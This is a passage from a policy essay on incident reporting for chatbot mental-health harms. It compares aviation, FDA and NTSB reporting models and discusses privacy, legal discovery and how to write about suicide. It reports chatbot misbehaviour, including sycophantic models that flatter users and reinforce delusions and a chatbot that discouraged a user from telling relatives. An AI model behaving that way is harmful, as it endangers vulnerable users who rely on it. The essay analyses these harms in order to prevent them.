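The objection to the 2005 act is that injured patients may never see what the hospital knew. After a woman suffered a severe brain injury at a Jacksonville hospital, her brother sued on her behalf and asked for the hospital's reports of adverse incidents. The hospital withheld some of them, arguing that the federal act protected them. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court sided with the family, because state law already required the hospital to keep those reports and Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see them.

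A similar law for chatbots could do more damage. Families often already have the transcript, which is roughly equivalent to the medical record, but they lack earlier complaints to the company, its test results and any warnings from its staff. If the company could shield those by sending them to a safety organisation, the law would hide the evidence of whether the company knew about the danger.

NASA's scheme largely avoids this objection because it protects people more than documents. A pilot who makes an honest mistake can report it within ten days and generally avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees the report. According to Wei and Heim, the scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had. They attribute its success partly to NASA's lack of power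 over airlines and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied the design and also had NASA run the programme, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run another FAA reporting programme, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

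Anonymity would also do little to protect an AI company. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report of a near-collision, and other pilots can still learn from it. But a report that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users became more flattering in late April 2025 would identify OpenAI without naming it. The scheme would better suit individual employees, such as a reviewer who sees dangerous conversations going unread and fears being fired for reporting it.

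The National Transportation Safety Board's approach is the most promising compromise. The board publishes its conclusions after a crash, but plaintiffs have to prove their case from the underlying facts. A similar law could stop plaintiffs from using a chatbot company's published post-mortem to prove fault, while leaving all the original evidence, including every transcript, complaint and test result, open to discovery. Congress would have to limit this protection to complete post-mortems, or companies would publish flattering ones and claim credit for openness.

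### Who owns a private conversation

To find the users a failure has harmed, a company has to read their conversations, which creates legal risks. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of chats without consent. If OpenAI hired more reviewers to look for chats in which ChatGPT reinforced a user's delusions, it could face another such lawsuit.

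Courts can also order disclosure without the user's agreement. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge told OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that conversations with AI deserve protection similar to that given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Injured users could still bring their transcripts to court if that protection belonged to them and they could waive it, but if companies could invoke it, they would have another way to withhold evidence.

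The attorneys general want more disclosure about chatbots and more protection for chats. Forty of them intervened in the Character.AI bankruptcy because a buyer could acquire conversations about users' mental health and relationships along with the business. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) adds that a new owner could reverse the company's restrictions on children. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. Deleting the chats quickly would protect users' privacy but could also destroy the only evidence of what the chatbots told them.

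Consent can resolve much of this conflict if a company asks for separate permissions. A user might let a developer's safety staff read a transcript but not let outside researchers see it or anyone publish any of it. A single checkbox covering all three would discourage people from reporting. Someone describing a breakdown will often mention a partner's affair or a child's illness, and the user can't consent for those people, so whoever handles the transcript should remove such details before sharing it.

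### Naming the dead and writing about suicide

Relatives may disagree about whether to make a death public. After Austin Gordon died by suicide at 40, his former partner, Megan, wanted everyone to know what had happened (Cole, 2026, *Tell Everyone*, 404 Media). Other families would find the same attention unbearable. The law gives little guidance, because the EU's data protection regulation does not cover the dead, and in the United States the right to sue for invasion of privacy generally ends at death.

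A public record can be useful without naming anyone. The court papers in Garcia's case identify her son by his initials, although she and the press have used his full name. An incident log could leave names out unless the closest relatives agreed to include them. It should also give only an approximate date and region, since a journalist could identify most people from an exact date of death, an age and a town.

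An entry's wording also matters, because coverage of suicide can put other people at risk. A 2020 BMJ review by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13 percent in the weeks or months after news of a celebrity's suicide, and found no clear effect from general reporting. An entry about a private individual probably carries less risk, but it could still affect a reader who is using the same chatbot in a similar crisis.

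The World Health Organization advises journalists not to describe the method or place of a suicide, quote from a suicide note, or attribute the death to one simple cause. It recommends saying where to find help and telling stories of people who got through a crisis. Much of this would apply to a log of chatbot incidents. The advice against naming a single cause would also make the log more accurate, because an entry reading "chatbot causes death" would leave out everything else in the person's life.

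Engineers need the exact words that the WHO would rather keep out of print. The developer and any investigator could work from a restricted file containing those words, while the public entry would describe the failure in general terms, for example that the chatbot "discouraged the user from telling relatives". Court filings don't separate the two. Kentucky's complaint quotes the most disturbing replies, and news stories repeated them. A family that has no other way to get answers has to go to court, where none of these precautions apply.

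### The cost of going first

A company that publishes its failures gives an advantage to competitors that don't. When OpenAI published an estimate of how many users showed signs of a crisis, the AI Incident Database recorded it as an incident involving ChatGPT. A rival with the same share of users in crisis but no published estimate would have no such entry, and the public could easily conclude that the rival was safer.

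A company can also lose users by fixing sycophancy. According to the New York Times investigation of OpenAI, tests before the April 2025 update suggested that people were more likely to return to the flattering model. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and the company set a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, people rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again.

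Companies have a reason to avoid measuring psychological harm from their chatbots at all. If an engineer proves that a model flatters people, for example, that finding is also an argument for a change that may reduce revenue. If the company decides against the change, the engineer's report becomes strong evidence for a plaintiff.

Requiring every company to publish the same figures on the same day would remove most of the penalty for disclosing first. There is some evidence that compulsory reporting also changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints fell further in states that closed this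 loophole.

A chatbot law would need careful definitions. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited vague rules about safety defects by denying that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problem it had disputed. The attorneys general's definition of a "delusional output" is vague enough that a chatbot company could use the same tactics.

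Mandatory public reports could also face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court thought the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. A requirement to publish the number of hospital admissions reported by users should be easier to defend than one to publish how many replies were "delusional", because a count of reported admissions is closer to plain fact.

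### Reporting, safeguards or a duty of care

Developers and their trade groups mostly favour specific safeguards over public reports. In January 2026 OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in backing a proposed California ballot measure focused on age checks, parental controls and independent audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, accepted California's SB 243 as more workable than a rival bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. SB 243 requires crisis referrals but only a limited yearly report.

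Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for the law after late amendments that they considered too friendly to industry. They mainly thought the law protected children too weakly, and were less concerned with the contents of the yearly report.

Tech Justice Law wants companies to owe users a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming them. Its latest lawsuits, announced in Tech Justice Law (2026), accuse OpenAI of negligence, including in the death of a 15-year-old. Supporters of this approach can fairly argue that a reporting law lets a company keep selling a dangerous product as long as it reports the injuries, while a duty of care makes the company pay for them.

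OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at a university, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This defense works against disclosure, because a company that investigates worrying conversations more thoroughly will find it harder to claim ignorance. Legislators could reduce this problem by judging companies on what they should have known, so that failing to investigate would not protect them.

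Clinicians have asked for safeguards and reporting. In early 2025 the American Psychological Association urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. The FDA's advisory panel later favoured a reporting channel for mental health devices. A doctor can tell a patient to stop using a chatbot at night, but can't learn from one patient whether a new model is making many people ill.

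The three proposals depend on one another. A plaintiff who claims that a company broke its duty of care has to show what the company knew or should have known, and earlier reports are good evidence of that. Legislators who require a safeguard, such as an interruption after several hours of use, also need reports to learn whether it works. Reporting alone is the weakest of the three because it doesn't oblige anyone to make the chatbot safer.

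### A body to receive the reports

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, medicine and nuclear power. Eight of the nine have more than an independent database. The systems differ in who reports, what counts as an incident, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. Wei and Heim's most important distinction is between learning from failures and holding companies responsible for them. The same body rarely does both well, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes.

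| Design | Existing example | Advantage | Difficulty with chatbot harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator receives compulsory reports | FDA | It can punish silence | Companies may interpret the rules narrowly |
| A body with no power to punish receives voluntary reports | NASA's aviation scheme | People can be frank | Companies may refuse to take part |
| A board investigates selected cases | National Transportation Safety Board | It can establish what went wrong | It can handle only a few cases |
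| One office receives reports and forwards them | The Coast Guard's National Response Center | Users need only one address | No agency yet has the job of acting on them |
| A non-profit keeps a public database | AI Incident Database | Companies cannot keep cases out | It has little inside information |

A body that relied on users to report incidents would miss most cases. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers with a product problem reported it to the shop or service provider, 26 percent to the manufacturer and 10 percent to a government agency. Brooks likewise complained to OpenAI. Chatbot companies would therefore have to pass serious complaints on to the body, as drug companies do. By one estimate, manufacturers submit about 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's MedWatch system because the law requires it.

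Near misses need a different reporting route. In one hospital study, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82 percent caused none. For a chatbot, a near miss might be a user who almost stopped taking medication on its advice but checked with a pharmacist first. Such cases can reveal a flaw before someone is injured. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting a near miss, which is a reason to send reports to an organisation like NASA rather than to a regulator.

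Too many separate reporting systems can be as unhelpful as none. Twenty-two US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate one another. European and US state rules on chatbots are already becoming similarly fragmented. A shared form would let companies report once and let researchers combine the results. Wei and Heim also raise antitrust law as a possible obstacle, because competitors that exchange safety information may fear accusations of collusion. Reporting to a common public body would avoid most of that risk.

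Wei and Heim don't calculate whether such a system would be worth its cost, and their examples come from industries where incidents are usually easier to recognise. But their distinction between learning and accountability suggests a workable way to divide the job between two bodies. In the case of the bookkeeper who believed that invoices contained secret messages, the developer would have to send her husband's complaint to a regulator, which could demand the company's records and fine it for hiding them. An employee who had noticed similar conversations weeks earlier could report them confidentially to a separate organisation with no power to punish. That organisation could warn other developers without naming the employee or the bookkeeper, whose lawyers could still obtain the original records.
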